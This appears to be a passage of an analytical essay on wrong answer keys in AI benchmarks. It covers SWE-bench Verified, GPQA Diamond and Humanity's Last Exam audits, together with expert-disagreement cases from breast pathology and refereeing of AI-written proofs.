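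AdVQA, a similar set that kept questions a model had answered wrongly, is an exception to the trend. Guo expected it to have more disputed answers than VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. Guo's explanation is that AdVQA's builders asked other people whether each question could be answered from the picture, and kept it only if at least two said yes. Guo offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it is consistent with what happened with ImageNet-A.

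For text, the evidence comes from audits that focused on questions that models missed. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question in their samples that at least one leading model got wrong. In most of their fifteen benchmarks, bad questions and answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures. The formula predicts a high share here because these benchmarks were easy and models already had close to perfect scores.

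*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found a milder contrast. It screened questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice set, and sorted them into those known to a language model and "boundary" questions. An automated auditor disputed the answer key for 6% of the 300 known questions and 21% of the 100 boundary questions. Some of those disputes may be the auditor's own mistakes, and it probably also errs more on harder questions.

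Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, pooled 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that combine text with images, from school diagrams to medical scans. Twelve models tried every question eight times. All twelve failed on 695 questions, and human review confirmed a defect in 27.8% of those, or about 193. Some of these defects were scoring faults, so the share with wrong answer keys is below 27.8%. In total, Yuan and colleagues confirmed 1,569 defective questions, or 6.7% of the pool. The questions that all twelve models failed were about four times as likely as the average question to have a confirmed defect.

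Both figures are probably too low, because people reviewed only the questions that at least three of five AI judges flagged, and the easiest questions never reached the judges. Even so, 27.8% is far below the 61% in ImageNet, although the two screens were about equally strict, keeping 3.0% and 3.8% of items. The pool included some very hard material, and sound questions that nobody can answer lower the share of errors.

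ZeroBench, one of the 18 sources, does not fit the theory well. Its builders required all the leading models of the time to fail, which should have collected many wrong keys. Yet 96% of its questions passed every filter that Yuan and colleagues applied, so the team found defects in at most 4%. The builders may have checked their questions very well, or AI judges may be unable to spot a wrong key in a question that no AI can answer. In the second case, the low figure is weak evidence that the keys are correct.

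### Coding tasks that a strong model kept failing

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that each ask a model to fix a reported problem in a real program. Hidden tests check whether the fix works, so they serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

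In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix does not need. One task rejected every solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, the original fix for one mathematics library repaired three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one. The first kind of flaw is closest to a scoring fault, since correct work fails, and the second is closest to a missing assumption. The 59.4% is therefore not a rate of wrong answers in the narrow sense.

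When OpenAI created the set in 2024, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove these defects. The reviewers had access to the code and the tests, but they still let at least 82 flawed tasks into the final 500.

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so it is unclear how much of the 59.4% comes from looking only at failures. Its later audit of a successor set, SWE-Bench Pro, suggests that flaws are common in such tasks even without that selection. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI examined all 731 public tasks in the set, first with an automated filter and then with investigator agents and five engineers per flagged task. It estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the set.

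Models do not always fail a broken task, either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the program's release notes. A screen that keeps only the tasks such a model fails would discard this flawed task as too easy. On SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the set must be both broken and passed, and an audit of failures alone would miss all of those tasks. Some broken tasks are passed because their tests are lax enough to accept incomplete fixes.

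## What expert disagreement during validation reveals

Audits that cover only models' failures miss wrong keys on the questions models are marked as getting right. A benchmark's builders can avoid this by having other experts answer every question before release, without seeing the key. David Rein and his colleagues did this for GPQA, their set of graduate-level science questions.

### GPQA's procedure and its cost

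Six people worked on each question. An expert wrote it, a second expert in the same field tried to answer it, and the author could then revise it once. A third expert answered the revised version. The two expert validators tested whether the question had one correct answer. Three skilled people from other fields also tried the revised version, with access to the web, to test whether it was hard.

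Rein put the total cost at about $120,000, excluding his own salary. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. By his rough breakdown, a question took 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each expert validation and 20 minutes for each non-expert attempt. The total was two hours and about $200 per question. Expert validation, which checked the key, took only a quarter of that time. It was still a much stronger check than the five-minute review for Humanity's Last Exam, because the validators had to produce an answer themselves.

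GPQA Diamond contains the questions that did best in validation. For each one, either both experts gave the official answer, or one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) adds that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly. Because experts had to be able to answer these 198 questions, Artificial Analysis's description of them as the most challenging in GPQA is true only for non-experts. The 65% expert score often shown beside Diamond results comes from the whole collection before any filtering.

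The non-expert condition is a failure screen that uses people instead of models, but its effect is mild. Suppose each non-expert independently matches a right key 34% of the time, their average on GPQA, and a wrong key 25% of the time, by guessing. The screen then keeps 73% of questions with right keys and 84% of those with wrong keys. This raises the ratio of wrong keys to right ones by about 15%, whereas the strictest ImageNet screen raised it about 13-fold.

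### Reading a 35% disagreement rate

The expert validators scored 65% on the unfiltered questions, but the other 35% don't all have key errors. Experts also get sound questions wrong, and even two specialists in the same subfield may know different things. Rein's team read every response and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had admitted or described their own mistake. Discounting those mistakes raises agreement to 74%.

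Let w again be the share of questions with a key error, m the chance that an expert misses a sound question, and s the chance that an expert matches a wrong key. The disagreement rate is then

(1−w)m + w(1−s).

The first term is experts' mistakes on sound questions, and the second is wrong keys that experts fail to match. A single measured rate can't determine three unknowns, so very different key error rates fit the same 35%:

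| Experts miss a sound question (m) | Experts match a wrong key (s) | Key error rate that gives 35% disagreement (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 39% |
| 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 20% | 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 10% | 8% |
| 35% | 10% | 0% |

The first row shows that 35% is not a strict upper limit, because experts sometimes agree with a wrong key, which hides the error. It is still a reasonable upper estimate if experts' mistakes on sound questions outnumber their accidental matches with wrong keys. This is probably true, since the mistakes experts admitted alone make up about 9% of all responses.

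The corrected figure of 26% is a less secure upper estimate because it excludes those 9% of responses but still misses every wrong key that an expert's answer matched. It also relies on the experts' own accounts. Some will have made mistakes they didn't notice or report, which raises the figure, and others may have accepted an author's wrong explanation, which lowers it.

The disagreement rate also depends on how many experts must dissent for a question to count as disputed. On a health-focused part of Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers' rate was 18%, but it rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough.

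### When experts agree with a wrong key

Agreement is better evidence than disagreement, but how much better depends on why experts match wrong keys. Suppose 750 of 1,000 questions have right keys and 250 have wrong ones. If two experts each match a right key 80% of the time, independently, both will match on 64% of the 750, or 480 questions.

Suppose first that each expert also independently matches a wrong key 10% of the time. Both then match 1% of the 250 wrong keys, or 2.5 questions. Since both also match 480 correct keys, a key that both experts agree with is right in 480 of 482.5 cases, or 99.5%.

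If instead a shared error, such as a common misconception or a mistake in a standard textbook, leads both experts to match 16% of the wrong keys, they match 40 wrong keys. The key is then right in 480 of the 520 questions where both experts match it, or 92%. A set of 198 questions chosen this way would contain one wrong key under the first assumption and about 15 under the second.

A builder can't tell from the experts' individual scores which case applies. If each expert matches 20% of the wrong keys, each agrees with 65% of all keys, as in GPQA. If their errors are independent, both experts match only 4% of the wrong keys, and 98% of the keys both match are right. If their errors overlap so that both match 16% of the wrong keys, 92% of the keys both match are right, again. To distinguish these cases, someone has to find out how the experts reached their answers.

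Rein suggested doing that by having authors and validators talk through each question together. He guessed that experts rarely match a key for the wrong reasons, but said he had no measurement to support this. Without one, he thought the share of sound questions in Diamond could be anywhere from 74% to 100%.

An expert's agreement with the official answer can hide a flaw in the question, as one GPQA example shows. The question asks for the "Kraus representation" of a quantum state, but Kraus operators describe processes that act on states, not the states themselves. The first expert accepted the official answer, said they had missed it through a careless mistake, and noted that a solver could find it by checking which options met certain mathematical conditions. The second expert noticed the wrong wording and proposed a correction, but the single round of revision was already over, so the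 wording stayed.

### A ceiling on useful scores

When people on Twitter found a mistake in that question and doubted the whole benchmark, Rein replied that many more of the questions probably had mistakes, but that this didn't make the set useless.

Rein treats the share of sound questions as a ceiling. If 74% of the questions in a set are sound, a model that improves from 40% to 60% is presumably answering more of them correctly, so the score still tracks scientific ability. Above 74%, further gains must come at least partly from questions with key errors. Some of those errors are predictable, such as typing mistakes and common misconceptions, and a model can learn to give the answer that the question writer probably had in mind. Rein thought this was an interesting skill in its own right, but different from answering science questions correctly.

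The argument depends on models mastering the sound questions before they start to match the faulty answer keys, which is only roughly true in multiple choice. A model that matches a quarter of the faulty keys by luck reaches the 74% ceiling while still missing about 9% of the sound questions. The ceiling is therefore approximate, and a score slightly above it may still reflect real progress.

The ceiling for Diamond is clearly well above 74%, unless models have become very good at matching wrong keys. In Vals AI's results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75%, and the best later model scored 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated," and Vals AI has stopped running new models on Diamond.

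### What scores of 96% imply about the keys

The best score Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, which leaves about seven questions where the model's answer differs from the key. Any wrong key the model didn't match must be among those seven. If it matched none of the wrong keys, the key error rate is at most 3.7%. The limit rises to 4.9% if it matched a quarter of them, as a blind guesser would, and to 7.4% if it matched half.

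The high scores are therefore good evidence that few of Diamond's keys are wrong only if models rarely match wrong keys. A model could match them by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by having seen the answers. GPQA is public, so its questions and keys may well have entered the training data, and a model that had memorised the set would score 100% however many keys were wrong. The scores also don't show that the seven remaining keys are wrong, since the model may have missed some hard questions.

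*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. It ranks 19,164 questions by how suspicious their answer keys look, and 874 of them (4.6%) exceed its natural cutoff. Six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in the pool (3.6%) exceed the cutoff, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

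On those six questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same option, which was not the keyed answer. The audit treated all GPQA keys as correct because non-experts couldn't judge them, so it attributed this pattern to strong models choosing plausible wrong options that question writers had included to trap non-experts. That is possible, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern. It would also be a little odd if options meant to trap non-experts misled mainly the strongest models. With only six questions to check, specialists could settle the matter by working out each one.

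*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a report by an independent researcher who used a language-model tool and manual review, estimates a much higher defect rate in GPQA Diamond, at least 26%. If every defect were a wrong key, the model that scored 96.3% would have to have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 86% of those questions. Memorisation could explain that, but a simpler explanation is that many of the defects do not make the key wrong. The causes the report lists include missing parameters and transcription mistakes, and as the Kraus question shows, a solver can often still tell which option the author meant. One researcher's verdicts across physics, chemistry and biology are also weak evidence until specialists have checked them.

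### Biopsies and the middle of a scale

The disagreements discussed so far happened because someone made a mistake, but experts can also disagree because a case lies close to the line between two answers. Medicine has unusually good records of this second kind.

Pathologists classify breast biopsies as harmless tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), or invasive cancer. In *Progress in Medicine* (2015), the pathologist Andrew Beck highlighted a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues that measured how often these diagnoses agree. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for benign tissue with atypia. *Lost in digitization*, a review of diagnosis from digital slides, cites similar results of 94% for invasive cancer and 37% for atypia.

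Researchers score pathologists against a reference diagnosis, which serves as the answer key. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* describes how three experienced pathologists produced one for each of 240 biopsies. They read every slide independently, then held several meetings and webinars to agree on each diagnosis. This process, called adjudication, settles disputed answers by examining the evidence and reasons instead of just counting votes. It can catch a feature that one reader overlooked. But in a close case the result is still a judgement, and three other specialists might have made a different one.

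The 48% may partly reflect that ordinary pathologists know less than the experts who set the key, but pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites results for pathologists who read the same biopsies again months later. They repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer, 84% of DCIS and only 53% of atypia. A pathologist who changes so many diagnoses of atypia can't agree consistently with any key, even a correct one.

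Atypia has the highest observed difficulty of these categories, although it is not the most advanced disease. It lies in the middle of the scale, so a reader can mistake it for either harmless tissue or cancer, whereas invasive cancer is at the end of the scale and can be misread in only one direction.

Results within DCIS show the same pattern. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports good agreement on high-grade DCIS but only moderate agreement on low-grade DCIS and on atypical ductal hyperplasia, the form of atypia that most resembles it. But agreement was also low on pleomorphic lobular carcinoma in situ, an aggressive-looking variant of another lesion, so position on the scale can't fully explain the disagreement.

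### Grading AI proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) records how experts judged much harder material. Four AI systems attempted ten mathematical research problems whose solutions were unpublished. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting proofs, with two or three assigned to each, and were not told which system had written it. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two grades counted as a pass.

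Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call a revision minor if they were confident that a specialist could fix the mistake without anyone needing to check the fix. This rule is sensible, but two careful referees can still apply it differently.

The hardest problem did not produce the most dispute in the editors' summaries. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry, and the summaries record no argument over rejecting all four attempts. One attempt relied on a theorem that its cited source does not contain. Another began with two inequalities that fail as soon as both shapes are enlarged. A referee may find a fatal flaw in a bad proof within minutes, even if solving the problem might take weeks.

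The disputes arose at the edges of the grades:

- On Problem 8, the referees debated whether one proof needed major revisions or deserved rejection. It depended on a "fact" that its citations did not support. The referees thought the fact was probably true, and spent a long time looking for a way to prove it.
- On Problem 10, a referee placed another proof between the same two grades, because its strategy worked but its main technical result had no proof.
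- On Problem 1, two referees agreed that a proof was correct, but one called it essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions to the writing.

None of these disputes affected whether a proof passed, though a case on Problem 2 came closer to the pass mark. The referees considered lowering a proof's grade from minor revisions because of an incorrect citation, but decided the error was too easy to fix to justify that.

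Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best system solved "six or seven" of the ten problems, and attributed the uncertainty to answers close to an unclear threshold. In the published decisions, that system passed six. A server error prevented it from submitting an answer to a seventh, which Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have solved. The threshold may therefore explain less of the uncertainty than Howlett suggested.

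Part of the difficulty was that a single grade covered several qualities. All three referees of one Problem 1 proof asked for minor revisions because of missing citations, not mathematical errors. For the third batch, released in October 2026, the organisers had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counted as correct. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine. Separate scores should prevent poor citations from being mistaken for mathematical errors, but proofs that score close to 0.5 will still be borderline.

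### Hard cases and borderline cases

Experts disagreed most about borderline biopsies and proofs, not about the most advanced disease or the hardest problem. But neither set of judgments is a clean test of how difficulty affects disagreement. The attempts on Problem 4 were all poor, and a nearly correct proof of the same result might have divided the referees more than anything else in the batch. Better AI systems will produce more proofs of that kind.

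GPQA's disagreements probably have a different mix of causes. If two physicists calculate different energies for the same quantum state from a fully specified question, at least one has made a mistake. This kind of disagreement may well increase with difficulty. But questions that ask for the "most likely" mechanism or the "best" treatment can have borderline answers, and so can questions with a missing assumption.

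The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. If an expert makes a calculation error, a colleague can point out the mistake, and more time or more reviewers will usually produce a better key. For a borderline biopsy, more reviewers can only show how evenly experts are split, and a key that lists one diagnosis as correct hides that split. Such a case has a key error in the second sense, because it has no single defensible answer.

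A builder can instead leave out everything on which experts hesitate or disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for AI proof checkers made this way from the June referee reports. Its builders first dropped one system whose proofs contained many errors, then kept only the proofs that the referees unanimously rated essentially flawless or unanimously judged to need major revisions. That left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones, so an evaluator that rejected every proof would get 81% of the verdicts right. The answer keys are probably very reliable, but the selection also removed the proofs that were hardest to judge, so an evaluator that does well on the remaining 16 may still do badly on borderline proofs.

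## Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam screened for questions that AI models got wrong, and its reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Both practices are likely to leave wrong answer keys in the finished set, and several groups have looked for them. In one check, experts disputed about 15% of the official answers, while in another, auditors left only 27% of the questions unchanged. These results differ mostly because the auditors checked different questions and counted different things as faults.

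### Cleaning before July 2025

Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions each before release, and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. If that figure comes from one of the samples, its margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

The bounty for reporting errors ran until 21 March 2025. Phan and colleagues then removed every question that a participant had correctly reported as faulty, and finalized the set at 2,500 questions on 3 April. They also identified questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but not without one, and people removed those that a web search would easily settle.

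That second step probably raised the key error rate among the remaining questions, much as a failure screen does. A model gets credit only if it matches the key, so the removed questions were ones on which a search had led to the official answer, and their keys were probably right more often than average. The size of the increase depends on how many questions the step removed.

### The FutureHouse audit

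FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried its technology on the exam's biology and chemistry questions, and some of the questions puzzled its staff. They brought in biologists and chemists to examine each official answer and the author's explanation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a mix of human review and AI-backed analysis.

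In July 2025 FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% (95% interval ±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects. It blamed the exam's incentives and released a smaller set of questions that had passed both human and AI checks.

The interval of ±3.7 points looks too narrow. A simple random sample would need about 580 questions to produce it, but the exam has fewer than 500 in biology, medicine and chemistry combined. FutureHouse may have checked most of the available questions, which would reduce the sampling error. Otherwise, the 3.7 points may be one standard error from a sample of about 150, in which case the 95% interval would run from roughly 22% to 36%.

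The 29% covers only answers that published research contradicts, and not all of the other 71% are confirmed. A question with no published evidence either way, or one that depends on an unstated assumption, can be faulty without being counted in the 29%.

### Three disputed answers

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, element 118, which sits below radon in the noble-gas column. Physicists first made it in 2002, which presumably explains the year in the question.

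FutureHouse had several objections. Laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, and nobody has measured its properties. Theory predicts that it would be a solid, not a gas, and some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble. Published inventories of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out.

The question has no single defensible answer, so it has a key error even if oganesson is not plainly wrong. The author could defend oganesson by replying that chemists often call the whole column "the noble gases", and that a few atoms are rarer than all the radon in the ground. But an atom of oganesson lasts about a thousandth of a second, so there was probably none on Earth for nearly all of 2002, and it is unclear whether a substance with a share of zero can be the rarest. Someone who counts only natural gases would say radon.

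A pharmacy question asked for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampoule opened in a sterile environment, meaning how long after opening staff may use the drug. The answer key is one hour. The question's writer cited chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the American standard for preparing sterile drugs. FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. An independent expert agreed. If they are right, the answer key is wrong, though the question itself is sound.

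FutureHouse also found a likely source of the mistake, a slide on the California pharmacy board's website that could lead a reader to apply the one-hour limit to ampoules. It noticed that AI research tools are often misled in the same way and give the official answer, which is scored as correct even though it is wrong.

The case against a third key is weaker. The question was which of several foods adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and the key is nectar. The question's author said that several papers record this, and pointed out that three of the other options name species from New Zealand, where no snakeflies live. FutureHouse could find no paper that records snakeflies eating nectar. A study of the stomachs of snakeflies and related insects consistently found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar.

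A failed search doesn't prove the key wrong, because one obscure observation would make it right. Nectar may also be the best of the listed options, since the New Zealand argument rules out everything except nectar and fungus. An auditor could therefore fail this question if the criterion is whether the literature supports the answer, but pass it if the criterion is which option is best.

FutureHouse chose these examples, so the other cases behind its 29% are probably no clearer on average. Its reviewers also saw the official answer and explanation from the start, which can bias their verdicts. A plausible explanation may persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong answer, while a reviewer looking for contradicting papers may give a weak one too much weight. The exam's rules also let contributors draw on unpublished research, and a literature search cannot confirm answers based on it.

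### The organisers' recheck

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. In a new expert review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, they found disagreement on about 18%. They consider that normal for benchmarks at this level, and note that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. The rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they intend to keep updating.

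The decision rule matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 150 of 1,000 keys are wrong and three reviewers check every key independently. Each objects to a wrong key 70% of the time and to a correct key 10% of the time.

| Rule for flagging a key | Wrong keys flagged | Right keys flagged | Share of all keys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 146 | 230 | 38% |
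| At least two object | 118 | 24 | 14% |
| All three object | 51 | 1 | 5% |

The same reviewers, checking the same keys, produce an "error rate" of 5%, 14% or 38%, depending on the rule for counting a key as wrong. The two-reviewer rule gives 14%, close to the true 15%, but only because the 32 wrong keys it misses roughly cancel out the 24 correct keys it flags as wrong.

In the real recheck, the stricter rule cleared 28% of the questions with at least one dissenter, which lowered the figure from 25% to 18%. If it had cleared the same share of FutureHouse's disputed answers, the 29% would have fallen to 21%. The comparison is rough because FutureHouse looked for contradictions in the literature and didn't count votes. But it suggests that the rule could explain most of the gap between 18% and 29%, and sampling error could easily explain the rest.

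The stricter rule is not necessarily better. A lone dissenter on the ampoule question may be the only reviewer who knows the pharmacy standard, and a lone defender of the key on the snakefly question may be the only one who has read the right paper. A vote count doesn't show whether a lone reviewer knows more than the others or has made a mistake, but adjudication at least gives the others a chance to find out. Both teams also had a stake in the result. Phan and colleagues were checking their own exam, and FutureHouse was checking one that its own technology had been tested on.

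### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) was a much larger audit, covering all 2,500 questions. It kept 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Another version of the paper reports 641 kept and 1,170 revised, with the same number uncertain.

The work had two stages. First, outside experts judged the question, the official answer and the author's explanation separately. Several AI models then tried each question eight times, and a further model-based step compared their answers with the key. In-house experts weighed these results and kept a question only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound, rather than just finding no fault.

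In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and AI models suggested others. The in-house experts chose one repair or combined several, trying to preserve what the question was meant to test. They left a question uncertain if settling it required a non-standard assumption, an outside authority or knowledge that the team lacked, or if the experts still disagreed.

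Zhai and colleagues kept 668 questions unchanged, or 27% of the exam. They changed the question, the official answer or both in 624 cases, or 25% of the exam, and only these changes can affect a model's score. In more than 500 of the revised questions, they corrected only the author's explanation, which is not used in scoring. The share of questions with key errors is therefore lower than the 73% that were not kept unchanged.

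The 25% figure is a rough estimate of the key error rate. Some of the 624 edits fixed notation that a solver could probably have understood anyway, but the 689 uncertain questions surely include some key errors. Assuming every edit corrected a real error, the rate is 25% if all the uncertain questions have correct keys and 53% if none of them do.

### Which fields had which faults

Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 types: five for the question, four for the answer and ten for the explanation. Outright wrong answers made up about 90% of the faults in official answers. Incomplete or ambiguous answers were rare. The faults in the questions themselves varied more by field:

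| Field | Most common fault in the question | Its share of question faults | Wrong answers as a share of answer faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Notation that changes the meaning | 40% | 89% |
| Physics | Missing information | 57% | 80% |
| Chemistry | Notation that changes the meaning | 58% | 69% |
| Biology and medicine | Factual error | 33% | 97% |
| Computer science | Notation that changes the meaning | 92% | 78% |

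The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for some of these. The percentages show the mix of faults within each field, so the 92% for computer science does not mean that most of its questions were faulty.

Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, the auditors reached firm verdicts much more often in some fields than in others. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, they judged over 90% of the questions sound but 35–40% of the official answers wrong, and left few undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm only 30–35% of the questions and a similar share of the answers. They rated most of the remaining questions in these fields uncertain rather than wrong.

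The second stage of the audit concentrated on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle an answer. The high rate of uncertainty in the humanities therefore partly reflects who did the checking, and may result more from the audit than from the questions themselves.

Some of the published repairs are clearly right. One mathematics key gave the wrong formula for the dimension of a space in algebraic geometry. A specialist can confirm the new key, n(n+1)/2, in a minute by subtracting (n+1)(n+2)/2 from (n+1)². A chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses for a protein complex and its attached fats, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions. With the corrected masses, the fat's mass matches that of cardiolipin, a component of cell membranes.

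Another repair is more debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller "draft" model propose words, which the main model accepts or rejects. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because the two jobs use different computing routines that round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical rate when the two sets of probabilities are identical. But if the question's author meant what an engineer would see in practice, the original answer may have been right, and the repair made the question easier by ignoring rounding.

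### What the repairs did to scores

Zhai and colleagues tested seven leading models of the time on the text-only questions, before and after the repairs, and averaged five attempts at each question.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
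| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

"Repaired questions" here means those with a changed question or answer. Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on these questions. DeepSeek's overall gain in the table is slightly above that range, at 11.5 points, and some gains in the paper's text differ from the table by up to a point. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max also have identical "before" scores in both columns, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

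The overall gain is about a quarter of the gain on the repaired questions, as expected if those questions make up about a quarter of the set and nothing else changed. The uncertain questions apparently stayed in the set with their original keys, so the "after" scores still depend partly on answers that the auditors could not confirm.

The repairs hardly changed the ranking, but they cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from about seven points to five. If the new keys are right, errors in the original key had exaggerated that lead.

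Every model did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. The repairs may have made the questions easier, for example by spelling out conditions that a solver previously had to work out. But error enrichment would produce the same result even if every repair were perfect, because even an easy question could pass the failure screen if its key was wrong. Once the key is corrected, models can answer many of these questions.

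A more serious possibility is that the repairs moved the keys towards the answers that models tend to give. In the AI part of the repair stage, the repairing model was given earlier models' responses as well as the official answer. Experts made the final choice, but if they accepted a mistake that several models share, those models would gain credit for it. Scores could rise whether a repair corrected a key or introduced a shared error, so the higher scores alone don't show which happened.

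The scores are consistent with the repaired keys having been chosen partly for agreement among models. Grok 4.1 trails Gemini 3 Pro by 19 points on the whole revised exam but by only six on the repaired questions, and choosing keys this way would narrow the gap. The gap would also narrow if the repaired questions were a mixture of easy ones that every model solves and very hard ones that none does. To find out, specialists could solve a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer.

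Zhai and colleagues also cite the models' improved calibration as evidence that the repairs worked. Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate, fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 on the repaired questions. This is weak evidence, because a confident model whose score rises from 14% to 52% will look better calibrated whatever caused the rise.

A better sign is that models' average confidence rose by between 2 and 11 points after the team repaired faulty wording. Models generate their confidence scores without access to the answer key, so changing the key can't explain the increase. Clearer questions would raise confidence, but so would easier questions.

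The team works at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops Qwen, so it was revising a test used to compare its own model with others. The scores show no obvious favouritism. Qwen3-Max's gain was the fourth largest of the seven on the repaired questions and the fifth largest on the whole exam. However, the reviewers were not blind, because they judged the official answer and explanation directly, as FutureHouse's experts did.

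### A closer look at physics

Many of the verdicts in physics were uncertain, so it is unclear how many of its answer keys are wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of AI monitors for which they needed reliable physics answers. They closely reviewed the exam's 99 text-only physics questions that had exact answers and required several steps of reasoning. They found that the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them, and reported these errors to the organisers.

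Most of the 16 questions are sound but have wrong answers in the key. The team corrected the key for 14 of them and kept them in its study. It dropped another 11 questions during labelling because they were inconsistent, were too loosely specified or had more than one defensible answer. Three of these were set in invented universes whose rules did not determine a unique result. Another used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. The key assumed a maximum of ten million cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice.

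At most two of the 16 wrong answers can belong to the 11 dropped questions. Therefore, between 25 and 27 of the 99 questions, about a quarter, had a key error of either kind, compared with 16% for wrong answers alone. With only 99 questions, the true rate of wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%. The team also selected the questions for multi-step reasoning, so they were not a random sample of the exam's physics questions.

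Yeadon and colleagues reached a verdict on most of the questions they examined, whereas Zhai and colleagues left much of the physics set undecided. Differences in which questions were selected may explain part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that the right specialist could settle many of the "uncertain" physics questions.

### Why the percentages differ

The audits used different questions and counted different things:

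| Source | Questions | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, before release | Sample of the exam | Experts dispute the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, recheck | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts dispute the answer | 18% |
| The same recheck | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disputes the answer | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
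| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 multi-step physics questions | The answer is wrong or physically impossible | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | The auditors changed the question or the answer | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | The auditors did not keep the question unchanged | 73% |

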